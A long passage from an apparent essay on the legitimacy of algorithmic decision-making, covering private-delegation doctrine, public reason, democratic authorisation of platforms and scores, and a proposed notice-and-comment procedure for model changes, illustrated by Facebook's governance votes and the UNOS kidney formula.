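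American constitutional law restricts the delegation of regulatory power to private parties, though courts seldom use this restriction to strike down laws. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a statute that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. The court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they would regulate.

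Congress then tried letting boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1940, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, because the boards were subordinate to the agency.

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the court applied these precedents to a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for groups such as poor and rural households. Telecommunications companies pay a percentage of their revenue into the fund. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculates the percentage each quarter by dividing the fund's projected expenses by the companies' projected revenue. The percentage was 25.2% in the first quarter of 2022. A private non-profit company, the Administrator, prepares the projections, and the challengers argued that the Administrator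 was really setting the charge.

The court disagreed by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the Administrator's board and approves its budget. The FCC also decides by regulation who can receive subsidies and how to calculate them, and the Administrator must ask it what any unclear rule means. The FCC can revise the projections before it sets the percentage. Anyone who objects to something the Administrator has done can ask the FCC to review it afresh.

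The challengers replied that the FCC almost always accepted the Administrator's figures. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion held that this didn't matter because the recommendations can't take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". She added that a low rejection rate can mislead, since staff may settle disagreements informally before the figures become public, or there may be little to disagree about. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion but questioned whether the doctrine against private delegation was viable.

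### Testing a vendor's threshold

Suppose a federal benefits agency buys software that gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100 and suspends payments above a set threshold. Before signing the contract, officials see how many honest claimants would have their payments suspended at thresholds of 60, 70 and 80, and they choose 70. The arrangement easily passes the test in *Consumers' Research* because the agency made the decision and the vendor only made a recommendation.

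Suppose the vendor set the threshold at 70 without telling the agency. A court might treat the agency's decision to buy the product as approval. But the Administrator had much less discretion than this vendor. It worked under detailed public rules and "may not make policy", whereas the vendor has decided how many honest people should lose their payments for each fraud the agency catches. A court that gave weight to that part of Kagan's reasoning could ask whether any official had approved the threshold itself.

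The agency's position is weakest if the vendor later lowers the threshold to 65 in an update. People with scores between 65 and 70 then lose their payments, and nobody in government has agreed to the change. In this case the vendor seems to be governing in the way the doctrine forbids.

An agency could easily cure this defect by having an official click "approve" on every update. Kagan's test would probably be satisfied even if the official read none of them, since the agency can give its approval freely. Calo and Citron would still object that the official didn't understand the change. The constitutional test therefore protects the agency's right to reject an update, but does little to ensure that officials consider whether to use it.

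The doctrine also has limited reach. *Consumers' Research* concerned a federal agency, but most of the systems Calo and Citron describe belong to states, which have their own law on delegation. Software vendors, unlike the coal producers in *Carter Coal*, also don't usually regulate their competitors.

### Platforms that enforce the law

Governments also make platforms enforce laws against their users. Under a 1998 American copyright law, a platform avoids paying damages for users' infringements if, among other things, it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. If the user objects, the platform must restore the material within about two weeks unless the owner goes to court. In 2017, Germany went further and required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. The EU's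 Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the German rules.

Deciding whether a post is unlawful is normally a court's job, so we can ask the same questions about these platforms as about agencies. The legislature has set a standard, since the platform is supposed to apply copyright or criminal law rather than its own taste. But the standard rarely settles how the software should work. Suppose an engineer sets a platform's filter to block any upload that matches more than ten seconds of a film. A critic then can't post a review that quotes twelve seconds, even though the legislature's exception for criticism makes the quotation lawful.

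Fines can also lower the threshold for deletion. A network that is penalised for leaving up unlawful posts, but not for deleting lawful ones, has good reason to delete whatever looks doubtful. The EU's highest court recognised this danger in 2022, when it upheld a duty on platforms to keep out copyrighted works but said that a filter unable to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. The Digital Services Act adds a duty to give users reasons and a way to appeal. These are familiar safeguards for delegated power, and they make sense here because the state is responsible for what it orders companies to do.

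A platform that removes lawful posts under its own stricter rules isn't carrying out the state's orders. But the same moderator may enforce both the platform's rules and the state's, so users can find it hard to tell whose rule they have broken.

### Power that the state never had

Delegation theory is about whether a public body had the right to transfer a power and whether it kept enough control afterwards. Neither question makes much sense for the weight Facebook gives to comments when it ranks posts. The American government couldn't have delegated the power to decide which political posts people see first, because the First Amendment would generally forbid it from making that decision itself. A small bank that lends its own money has not taken over a public task either.

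Corporate power depends on the state. Legislatures create corporations, courts enforce their contracts, and Section 230 shields platforms from many lawsuits. Anderson makes a similar point about employers, whose sweeping powers depend on employment law. This is a good reason to hold legislators responsible for the laws they write, but it doesn't make every legal permission a delegation. If it did, a baker who set the price of bread would be exercising public power, and the theory would give us no way to distinguish the baker from Northpointe.

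When the Federal Housing Finance Agency approves a credit score for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, its decision gives a private formula public force. This looks similar to the coal boards of 1940, which proposed prices for a federal agency to approve. A lender that uses the same score for its own loans without being required to has made a private choice.

Since the state didn't delegate this power to Facebook, we can't condemn its choice of weights as a misuse of borrowed authority, but that doesn't mean Facebook was entitled to make the choice. Lazar argues that computational systems create new relations of power as well as strengthening old ones, and a new power needs its own justification.

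### Cordelli's case against private decisions

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli thinks some delegations are wrong even when a legislature approves them and the contractor does good work. Her argument in *The Privatized State* (2020) starts from Immanuel Kant's account of why we need a state. Without one, people would have to rely on their own judgment about what others owed them. Even if everyone meant well, the strong would impose their private judgment on the weak. A legitimate state solves this problem by deciding such questions in everyone's name.

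Cordelli argues that widespread privatisation brings the problem back. A contract can't cover every case, so a company that runs a welfare programme or a prison has to use discretion, and some of its decisions will change what people are entitled to. She thinks these decisions count as the public's own only if the people making them have permission and also belong to a public administration organised to act on the public's behalf. A contractor's employees don't belong to one, so a contract can't give them the standing to decide.

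This fills the gap in the argument from expertise. However good Northpointe's criminologists were, they would still be private employees deciding how the state should judge offenders.

One objection is that a decision is public if a public body made the policy and can change it, regardless of who employs the programmer. A civil servant who picks a fraud threshold without guidance or review imposes a private judgment, just as a vendor's engineer would. Idaho's budget tool came from inside the government, and when lawyers questioned the employees who had worked on it, each blamed somebody else. By contrast, an engineer at a private firm who codes a threshold that officials have chosen and published seems to impose no private judgment.

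Cordelli can accept part of this, since she wants public administration itself to be reformed and made more democratic. But the objection seems to weaken her case against vendors whose work officials really control, though not against vendors that set the threshold themselves. On either view, an official should have chosen what counted as high risk in Wisconsin and been able to tell Loomis why.

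## Public reason and democratic authorisation

OQ never consented to SCHUFA's formula, and no legislature gave Facebook the power to rank posts. If these companies have a right to choose their settings, it must rest on something other than consent or legislation. Political philosophers face this problem with the state, since hardly anyone has consented to be governed. Some argue that power is rightful if its holders can justify it with reasons that everyone subject to it could accept. Others argue that the people subject to it must have authorised it through a process that gave them an equal say.

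### Reasons that everyone could accept

A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist may share a country and never agree on how to live. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how the state could rightfully impose laws on all three. He assumed that citizens are reasonable, meaning they propose only rules they would accept themselves. They also recognise that sensible people will disagree about hard moral questions, because the questions are complex and people's experiences differ. Rawls concluded that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable citizen would reject.

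Officials therefore need "public reasons" for those essentials. Public reasons appeal to widely shared ideas, such as equal political rights and free speech, or to common sense and uncontroversial science. A passage of scripture is a private reason because citizens of another faith could reasonably reject it, even if it is true.

Reuben Binns applied public reason to software in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018). When a bank's model refuses a loan, the bank and the applicant may disagree about what the model should take into account, and explaining how it works won't settle that. Binns suggests that public reasons give them common ground. A bank that marked down divorced applicants because its owner thought divorce sinful would have no public reason for doing so, but it would easily have one for marking down applicants with recent missed payments.

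Rawls didn't require public reasons for most political questions, let alone for a bank's lending policy. But he applied his theory to society's "basic structure", meaning major institutions such as the courts and the economy. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that some AI systems now belong to the basic structure because they shape how those institutions work. If so, citizens can demand a public justification for a score that most lenders use, though probably not for a shop's ranking of kettles.

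### Where public reasons run out

Stone and Mittelstadt object that public reasons often can't settle how to design a system. Rawls wanted public reasons to be "complete", meaning that people could use them to answer most questions without relying on private values. That is plausible when the question is whether citizens should have equal votes, but much less so when it is where a system should set a threshold.

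Their example is a tool that predicts reoffending. Suppose a court is choosing between two thresholds for 1,000 defendants.

| | Detained, but would not have reoffended | Released, and reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 150 | 50 |
| Higher threshold | 60 | 110 |

The higher threshold spares 90 people a needless detention and leads to 60 more people reoffending. Every reasonable citizen can accept that liberty and safety both matter and still not know which threshold to choose. The choice depends on contested questions, such as how jail affects someone's job, mental health and family, and how wrongful detention harms the community. Stone and Mittelstadt think people can decide such questions only by drawing on private reasons.

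Public reason is still useful because it rules out some settings. A hospital that knows its score ranks Black patients below equally ill White patients would struggle to defend that score to the Black patients. But many settings pass the test, and someone has to choose among them.

Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions. People in one profession may share enough beliefs to settle the details, and public reasons may be complete enough for systems that belong to the basic structure, as Gabriel describes. The second exception looks too generous. Courts clearly belong to the basic structure, yet public reasons still leave open the choice between the two thresholds. Similarly, Facebook can't work out from free speech and equal political rights whether a comment should count for five likes or fifteen.

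Feeds also make it harder to maintain the neutrality between ways of life that many followers of Rawls want from a government. A legislature need not take a view on whether people should read poetry or gossip, but a feed has to rank one above the other. Lazar adds that users can do on a platform only what its designers have made possible, so a designer who leaves a feature in place is more implicated in how people use it than a legislator who fails to ban something.

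### Lazar's case for democratic authorisation

Lazar starts from three values. Individual liberty is protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. Relational equality means living as moral equals, under institutions that reflect that equality. A society has collective self-determination when its members jointly shape the terms on which they live.

An executive who can cut a publisher's reach at will threatens all three values. The executive can treat the publisher wrongly, stands above everyone who depends on the feed, and alone sets terms that many people live under. Strict procedures reduce the risk of wrongful treatment and restore some equality, because people can then hold the executive to the rules. But if the executive also writes the rules, the people subject to them still aren't governing themselves. Lazar concludes that the right to govern has to come from the community,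 through democratic procedures.

Moral disagreement strengthens the argument for democratic authorisation. Whoever decides how heavily a recommender weights comments has to judge how much hostility is acceptable for the sake of livelier conversation. Lazar thinks that someone who makes that judgment for others without authorisation fails to respect their equal ability to make it. Authorisation also affects what people can complain about when things go wrong. Voters who authorised officials to set a bail threshold accepted some risk of honest mistakes, but nobody agreed to bear that risk from a company that took on the task without authorisation.

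In his paper on explanation, Lazar argues that authorisation must also be informed and public. He imagines a town that deputises 100 residents as litter constables. A computer picks them at random, tells only them and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop, but he can't prove he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the man any authority.

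A legislature that authorised companies to rank people by secret formulas would have a similar problem, because citizens couldn't tell what they had permitted or when to withdraw permission. Lazar thinks a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether the right people are using the power and whether they are keeping to its limits, though he doesn't expect everyone to understand every detail.

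### Equal influence

Stone and Mittelstadt reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Living with other people always limits our freedom, so they think the real objection to power is that some people get to decide for others. Democracy addresses this by giving each person the same capacity to affect the decision, though they don't promise that the decisions will be fairer.

One difficulty is that millions of people can't vote on every system, and a legislator has far more influence over a bill than a voter does. Stone and Mittelstadt reply, following Kolodny, that institutions can keep representatives beholden to voters. Voters need free elections, clear policies to choose between, and ways to contest decisions afterwards. Such institutions narrow the gap in influence, though it is hard to see how they could close it.

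Another difficulty is that most voters know nothing about ranking weights. Stone and Mittelstadt answer with the example of insurance. Legislators and regulators decide who may sell it, how much capital an insurer needs and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, but they let insurers set individual premiums. They could set similar limits for automated decisions and leave the technical details to experts.

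This works well when the details are technical. But Stone and Mittelstadt's own example of reoffending shows that choosing a threshold can involve a moral judgement on which reasonable people disagree. If legislators set general guidelines and left that threshold to the experts, they would be delegating the decision that most needs authorisation.

Finally, no real democracy gives people equal influence, since those with more money or education have more of it. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a fairly equal process confers some, though a very unequal one may confer none. On this view, a law written largely by platforms' lobbyists would do little to authorise the platforms' power.

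### The Oversight Board

Facebook's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, is a good test of these arguments because it does much else well. Its members have included former judges and a former Danish prime minister. Facebook agreed to obey its rulings on individual posts and to respond to its advice on policy.

In 2021 the board reviewed Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. It received more than 9,000 public comments and published detailed reasons. It found that Facebook had been right to suspend him, but that the company's rules didn't provide for an indefinite suspension, and it gave Facebook six months to decide on a proper penalty.

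Lazar denies that Facebook's Oversight Board has authority to govern, because the company created it unilaterally. This has practical consequences, because the company also decided what the board could review. In the Trump case, the board asked how the News Feed had affected the visibility of his posts, and Facebook declined to answer. In January 2025 the company, by then called Meta, loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily, but had no power to reverse them.

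Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, make a similar complaint about companies that invite the public to help design their systems. They argue that participation lacks "teeth" if developers can exclude participants or ignore their suggestions whenever they like, and they compare such developers to a benevolent dictator. The Oversight Board had some power, since Facebook had promised to obey its rulings on posts, but Facebook decided how much power to give it.

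American federal judges can pass Lazar's test even though voters don't elect them, because a constitution and an elected Congress established their courts, and citizens can work to change both. Facebook's users can't amend the board's charter. If a parliament had set up the board with the same members, the board might have made the same rulings with a much better claim to authority.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators certify independent bodies to hear users' disputes with platforms. In 2024, Ireland's regulator certified Appeals Centre Europe, which started with money from the Oversight Board's trust. This certification gives it better authorisation than the board has, but it has less power because its decisions don't bind the platforms.

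### Himmelreich's objections

*Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, distinguishes four meanings of the term: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits, and shared governance. It argues that the first three are good only if they serve the interests and values of the people affected, so the term ultimately refers to governance.

*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich 2022) opposes calls for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich's first objection is that AI doesn't need this kind of legitimation. On Maas and Moreno Inglés's reading, he argues that democratic participation is burdensome, and that coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives or involvement in a system of cooperation could justify the burden. Himmelreich thinks AI adds none of these. A court that uses a risk score could already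 lock people up, and on this view the score's effects on defendants are attributable to the court.

Maas and Moreno Inglés concede that a single application may create no new coercion, but reply that people in modern societies can't avoid AI as a whole. This is a very broad use of the word "coercion", since people can't avoid electricity or accountants either.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) give a better reply for feeds in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*. A social network owes its existence and reach to its algorithms, so its effects could not have belonged to an earlier institution. Stone and Mittelstadt add that the issue is whether a system creates a new relationship, not how coercive or pervasive it is. A defendant whose bail depends partly on a vendor's score is in a new relationship with that vendor, even if the court has no more power than before.

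Himmelreich's second objection is that democratising AI is redundant because existing institutions already subject private conduct to democratic government. An employer that hires with software still has to obey discrimination law, and voters can elect people who will change that law.

Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave important choices open. If a law permitted generative AI only when its output carried a watermark, citizens wouldn't thereby have decided that companies may replace their translators with it. The same gap exists inside government. Civil servants in Dutch municipalities have developed algorithms without any policy decision by politicians. Even a law that does address a practice may have ignored some of the people it affects.

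A good reply on Himmelreich's behalf is that legislators often leave people free on purpose. A newspaper, for example, shouldn't need a parliamentary vote to drop its crossword. Wielinga and Buijsman limit their claim to cases of domination, in which some people determine the conditions of others' lives and those others have no comparable influence over them. Both sides can therefore agree that the law's silence sometimes amounts to permission, but they disagree about when it does.

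The third objection is that the people with the most at stake often lack the time, money and connections to take part, so demanding procedures can favour people who are already well off. Wielinga and Buijsman accept this danger and suggest paying participants. They also suggest that participants focus on governing systems rather than designing them, since helping with design can amount to unpaid work for a company.

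Himmelreich also calls the proposal morally myopic and thinks it would create oversights and moral problems of its own. For example, public meetings about a tenant-screening score might produce a better score while everyone ignored the housing shortage. That seems a real risk, but it applies to most single-issue politics.

Himmelreich's last objection is that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it, since a majority might be content with a hiring tool that discriminates against a minority. Wielinga and Buijsman agree that majority voting isn't enough, but they expect participation to help if the process gives oppressed groups real weight. Himmelreich seems right that participation may not be the best remedy. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health score by analysing patients' records, and a vote among patients would probably have missed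 it.

The objection has less force against people who value democracy for other reasons. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) distinguishes instrumental arguments, which hold that democratic decisions turn out better, from non-instrumental ones, which hold that democracy prevents illegitimate authority or coercion. Lazar relies on both kinds, while Stone and Mittelstadt rely only on non-instrumental arguments. Evidence that experts make better decisions would count against the instrumental arguments but not the non-instrumental ones.

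Wielinga and Buijsman also cite evidence that people value taking part whatever the outcome. In a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided goods among members of a group, who could then discuss and change the division. About 80% of the groups changed nothing, yet having the option made people see the process as fairer. As Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, participants may have discovered that the algorithm's division was hard to improve. The experiment also measured only what people thought was fair, which doesn't settle who has the right to decide.

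Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, defend democratisation more generally. They argue that eight common sceptical arguments seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratisation may have drawbacks but warn against dismissing it too early. This is a more modest position than claiming that every AI system needs democratic control.

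The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Himmelreich also wants to democratise AI, by making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and Stone and Mittelstadt cite him with approval when they propose using existing legislatures and regulators. An essay from Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, goes further, arguing that democratic legitimacy requires increasing direct democratic control over AI in practice, and that journalists and activists are essential to achieving this.

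### A public before a vote

That emphasis on journalists recalls the American philosopher John Dewey's *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Dewey thought that a public forms when people realise that other people's dealings affect them seriously enough to need regulating. He worried that people in industrial societies felt the effects of distant decisions but couldn't trace the causes or find others in the same position. He valued voting, but he put more weight on the debate and inquiry that came before it.

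On a Deweyan view, then, letting users vote wouldn't by itself fix a platform's democratic deficit. Facebook held user votes for a few years. In the last, in 2012, about 670,000 of its billion users voted, nearly nine in ten of them against the company's plans, which included abolishing the votes. Facebook went ahead because turnout was far below the 30% it required. A Deweyan would say that most users had no way to learn what was at stake or to work out a common view. Personalised feeds make that harder, and many users would discuss the plans in those same feeds.

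Dewey compared citizens to shoe wearers, who know best where a shoe pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. His comparison divides the work between citizens and experts better than the insurance example does, because citizens judge the results as well as setting limits beforehand. A borrower doesn't need to understand a credit model to report that it treats her badly.

A public that knows how recommender and scoring systems harm it also needs some power over the people who make them. BuzzFeed's chief executive told Facebook what its new objective was doing to his staff, but the decision still belonged to Zuckerberg.

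### When ordinary legislation is enough

Stone and Mittelstadt would generally leave authorisation to existing legislatures and regulators. Lazar favours regulation but doubts that it is always enough. He thinks the standard should rise with the stakes, which depend on how seriously power affects people, how much of their lives it reaches and how few people hold it. If a platform pervades people's lives, he thinks its authority should come from the people it governs, and that a state's permission is no substitute.

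Ordinary legislation is enough to authorise a small bank's lending threshold or a shop's ranking of its own products. Legislators knew that banks turn people away when they banned some reasons for doing so and left the rest to the banks.

A credit score that nearly every lender uses needs more specific authorisation than a general permission to run a business, because applicants can't avoid it. A legislature can provide this by deciding openly what the score may predict and what data it may use, or by giving that job to a regulator. German law already does part of this. In the United States, a 2018 law required the Federal Housing Finance Agency to set standards for approving mortgage scores.

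Scores that courts and benefits offices use should meet a stricter test, because the state is responsible for those bodies' decisions. Legislators or officials answerable to them should choose each score's target and threshold. Nobody in Wisconsin's government seems to have done this for COMPAS.

Dominant feeds are the hardest case. Congress passed Section 230 eight years before Facebook existed, so it can't have been judging Facebook's objective. Congress's silence since then could mean approval, but it could equally reflect deadlock or fear of the First Amendment. The EU has a better claim to have authorised the feeds its citizens use, because the Digital Services Act deals with recommender systems directly. That seems sufficient for small adjustments, such as how long someone must watch a video before it counts as a view, but not for a change like Facebook's in 2018, which altered how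 parties campaigned and which the Act would still largely leave to the company.

A legislature's authority is also limited to its own territory. Congress can't authorise Facebook to reshape Polish politics, because Poles don't elect Congress. The EU can act for Poland but not for Nigeria, and some of Facebook's users live in countries where nobody can vote in a free election. A company that applies one objective worldwide therefore can't get full authorisation from any one legislature.

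A legislature that chose a feed's objective itself might also be tempted, as Texas was, to favour some political views. A statute could reduce that danger by specifying who must have a say in the objective and leaving the choice to them.

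## Notice and comment for model changes

American government agencies write thousands of rules that no voter or legislator approves. So since 1946, the Administrative Procedure Act has required them to show most new rules to the public and respond to objections before the rules take effect. A legislature could require the same of a company that runs a dominant feed or produces a score that nearly every lender uses. The people affected still wouldn't have a vote, but the company could no longer change an important setting without telling them and giving reasons.

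### How the procedure works

An agency first publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, so people hear about it while it can still change. Courts usually expect the agency to disclose the main studies behind the proposal too, because it is hard to criticise a conclusion without seeing the evidence. Anyone may then send written comments, typically for 30 to 60 days. Comments are an easy way for officials to learn about problems they may not know of, such as a form that doesn't work on a phone or a deadline that falls in the middle of harvest.

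Under the Act, the agency must consider the comments and publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose (National Archives text). These statements are often very long because courts expect agencies to answer every significant objection. An agency may reject even a popular objection if it has a good reason. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, which gives people time to prepare.

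People harmed by the rule can ask a court to overturn it. Judges check the agency's procedure and reasoning, not whether they would have chosen the same rule. In 1981 federal regulators scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because most carmakers planned to fit belts that owners could easily detach. The Supreme Court rejected that decision in 1983 because the regulators hadn't explained why they didn't simply require airbags. The Court left the choice of rule to the regulators but required them to reconsider it.

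An agency may skip notice and comment if it finds "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). Repealing a rule takes the same steps as making one, as the Service noted in the 2016 edition.

### Raising the weight on comments from 1 to 15

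Suppose a social network with hundreds of millions of users wants to raise the weight on comments from 1 to 15. Its notice would include both numbers, the purpose of the change, the starting date and the countries affected. It would also describe alternatives, such as a weight of 5 or a higher weight only for comments between friends. If the network promised "better conversations" without mentioning the weight, it would repeat the mistake Arkansas made when it left its home-care algorithm out of a published notice.

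The company would also publish its test results. Suppose it tried the new weight on 1% of users for eight weeks and got these invented figures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Comments per user | +9% |
| Hostile comments per user | +22% |
| Share of posts that users call worth their time | −3% |
| Reach of friends' posts | +6% |
| Reach of local newspapers | −14% |

The notice should admit that a test on 1% of users can't show how publishers would respond if the new weight applied to everyone.

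Anyone could comment, including people without an account. A newspaper editor might explain what losing 14% of the paper's reach would do to its staff. A researcher might point out that the company tested only English-speaking users. A disability group might say that its members read a lot but find typing painful, so the new weight would give their preferences less influence. The company could ignore insults, but it would have to answer these points. It would also have to explain why it chose a weight of 15 over 5, which it could hardly do without testing 5.

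The company would then announce its decision and its reasons at least 30 days before the change. If the comments persuaded it to choose 8 instead of 15, it could go ahead. If it decided to demote all posts with links, it would have to start again, because nobody would have had a chance to object to that. Six months later it would publish the same measures for the whole service, including any effects of publishers changing what they write.

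Deciding who should review the decision is harder. A regulator that could choose the weight would have the kind of power over political speech that Texas wanted. A reviewer who could only send a decision back, as the judges did with airbags, would be safer. That reviewer could find that the company had hidden a test result or ignored the editor, but could not rule that a weight of 15 was too high.

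In the United States, companies might challenge even a requirement to publish. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told Colorado officials that disclosures about automated decisions should contain only "factual and uncontroversial" content, and that requiring more would trigger stricter First Amendment review. Weights and test results are facts, but a company might argue that requiring it to justify its choices compels it to speak.

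Publishing the weight would also encourage people to write posts designed to draw comments. Spanish parties found in 2018, without a published weight, that attacks on opponents did well on Facebook, and a public comment period would at least let someone warn the company. Gaming is a more serious worry for systems that detect abuse. NetChoice argued that publishing the detection methods of chatbot companies would provide "a roadmap for circumvention", and the same applies to spam filters. A notice could therefore describe what a feed rewards without revealing how the company detects abuse.

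Trade secrets are a smaller problem for feeds than for credit scores. A platform can publish the weight its feed gives to predicted comments, as X has, without revealing the model that predicts who will comment. A scoring firm's formula is much of what it sells, so its notice could state what the score predicts, the kinds of data it uses and how many people would gain or lose 20 points, while a reviewer examined the formula in confidence.

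### Which changes need a notice

The procedure takes four months, with sixty days for comments, thirty to answer them and thirty before the change takes effect. No platform could wait that long for every adjustment, so the procedure needs a criterion for identifying the major ones.

The size of a change in a weight is a poor trigger for requiring notice. Multiplying every weight by 15 would leave every feed the same, since the order of posts depends only on how the weights compare. And if only increases above 10% required notice, a company could raise a weight from 1 to 15 without notice in 29 smaller weekly steps over about seven months.

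Measuring how a change affects people makes more sense. The company could rank the same posts for the same users under the old and new settings. A change might count as major if it replaced more than two of the average user's top 20 posts, or if any kind of publisher gained or lost more than 10% of its reach. These limits are starting points. The reviewer should define the kinds of publisher, because a company could hide a large loss for local newspapers inside a broad category called "media". Comparing the new settings with those of a year earlier would keep a company from disguising a major change as a series of small ones.

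A new objective should always count as major, because much of its effect comes later, when people adapt to it. A change to a score could count as major if it gives more than 1% of people a different outcome. The higher loan threshold in the earlier example would qualify, since it changed the outcome for 150 applicants in 1,000. A small bank could still make that change alone.

| Change | How the trigger would treat it |
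|---|---|
| Facebook's new objective in 2018 | Major |
| Comment weight from 1 to 15 | Major on the invented figures, because local newspapers lose 14% of their reach |
| X's four increases in its "not interested" penalty | Judged by their combined effect, since they came within a year |
| Daily retraining with the same objective and weights | Routine, unless the results drift past the limits |
| Blocking a new spam campaign | Urgent |
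| Two-week feed test on 1% of users | Exempt, because the company needs the results for its notice |

Notice and comment is hardest to apply to models that a company retrains every day. The objective and its weights stay the same, so people have a stable rule to comment on, but the predictions can change a lot in a year. The company could measure this drift by running last year's model on today's posts and comparing its predictions with the current model's. Some of the difference would arise only because the old model had never seen this year's news, so drift should require a published explanation before it requires the full procedure.

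Urgent changes need a faster route. Facebook adopted a change that reduced false health posts in spring 2020, and a four-month wait during a pandemic would have done harm. A company should also be able to undo a recent change at once if it goes badly, even though agencies generally can't repeal a rule that way. The danger is that companies will call every change urgent. A report published by ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that agencies take comments even when they claim good cause for skipping the usual process, and that they avoid claiming it for major rules.

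### Facebook's three votes

Facebook promised users a vote on some policy changes, as well as a chance to comment, until it abolished the votes in 2012. From April 2009, any change that drew more than 7,000 comments went to a vote of all users, according to Reason (2012), though the result was binding only if turnout reached 30%.

| Vote | Votes cast | Users | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
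| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | About 200 million | About 75% for the new terms | Adopted the new terms |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | Over 900 million | 87% for keeping the old terms | Adopted the new terms |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | Over 1 billion | 88% for keeping the old terms | Adopted the new terms and ended the votes |

The 2009 figures come from ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* and the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). The June 2012 figures come from the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. Turnout was below 0.5% in every vote. Facebook waived the 30% rule in 2009, when voters agreed with the company, but relied on it both times voters disagreed.

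Facebook had a fair point that 0.07% of users can't speak for a billion. But the December 2012 vote would have been binding only if over 300 million people had taken part, roughly the population of the United States. Researchers had already called the first vote "democracy theatre". In 2009, Facebook's general counsel said the company would lower the 30% threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but it was unchanged three years later.

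Comments seem to have achieved more than votes did. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Facebook's announcement of the final count, Schrage (2012) said the seven-day comment period and talks with regulators had led to clearer language on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliated companies. Those are modest gains, and the account is Facebook's own. The company said it would keep its "notice and comment process", but nobody outside the company could make it reconsider a decision. The votes also concerned Facebook's terms and data policy, not how it ranked posts.

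### How objectors changed the kidney formula

The best precedent for the full procedure is the formula that ranks American patients for donated kidneys. A 1984 law set up a national transplant network to match organs with patients, and a private non-profit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran it. Patients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the formula. The network publishes its proposals, takes comments and reports every year on who gets organs. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) and his talk for the research institute Data & Society describe how the network replaced its kidney formula.

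By 2003, older patients were often getting kidneys that would outlast them, while younger patients got older kidneys and later needed another transplant. The first serious proposal was to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. Robinson says in the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book* that many doctors liked this idea. But in a simulation, the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties tripled, while the share for people over 50 fell by about half.

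Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys, spoke against the plan at a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007. He argued that the formula would punish him for looking after himself, because he would be older when his kidneys failed. Robinson says the network gave up on a purely benefit-based formula after that meeting. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) dates a similar proposal to 2008, so Grawe probably didn't settle the matter alone.

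The next plan gave the best 20% of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest and matched the rest by age, with donor and recipient no more than 15 years apart. The government objected that this broke the law against age discrimination. The third plan kept the rule for the best 20% but allocated most other kidneys mainly by waiting time. The network released it for comment in September 2012, according to Eidelson (2013), and estimated that it would add 8,380 years of life annually. It took effect in December 2014.

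The new formula also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis instead of from the day a patient joined the list. People with poor access to health care tend to join late, and Robinson reports that the racial gap in transplant rates narrowed greatly afterwards.

Yet in thousands of pages of documents from a decade of debate, Robinson found hardly any discussion of one of the largest unfair differences. Typical waits for a kidney varied more than twofold between groups of states, partly because the system offered organs first within fixed zones. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to someone farther away in the New Jersey zone. The network scrapped the zones for lungs within days. In December 2019 it changed the kidney rules to favour patients within 250 miles, according to *United Network for Organ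 Sharing (UNOS) Database Analysis*.

People mostly comment on what a proposal contains, so a company that publishes the weight its formula gives to comments will hear little about the rest of the formula. The American procedure partly addresses this by letting anyone petition an agency for a new rule. The transplant network has also begun asking for views before it drafts a formula. In 2022, it had 431 people compare imaginary patients to show which factors mattered most to them, ahead of drafting its next kidney formula (OPTN, 2022).

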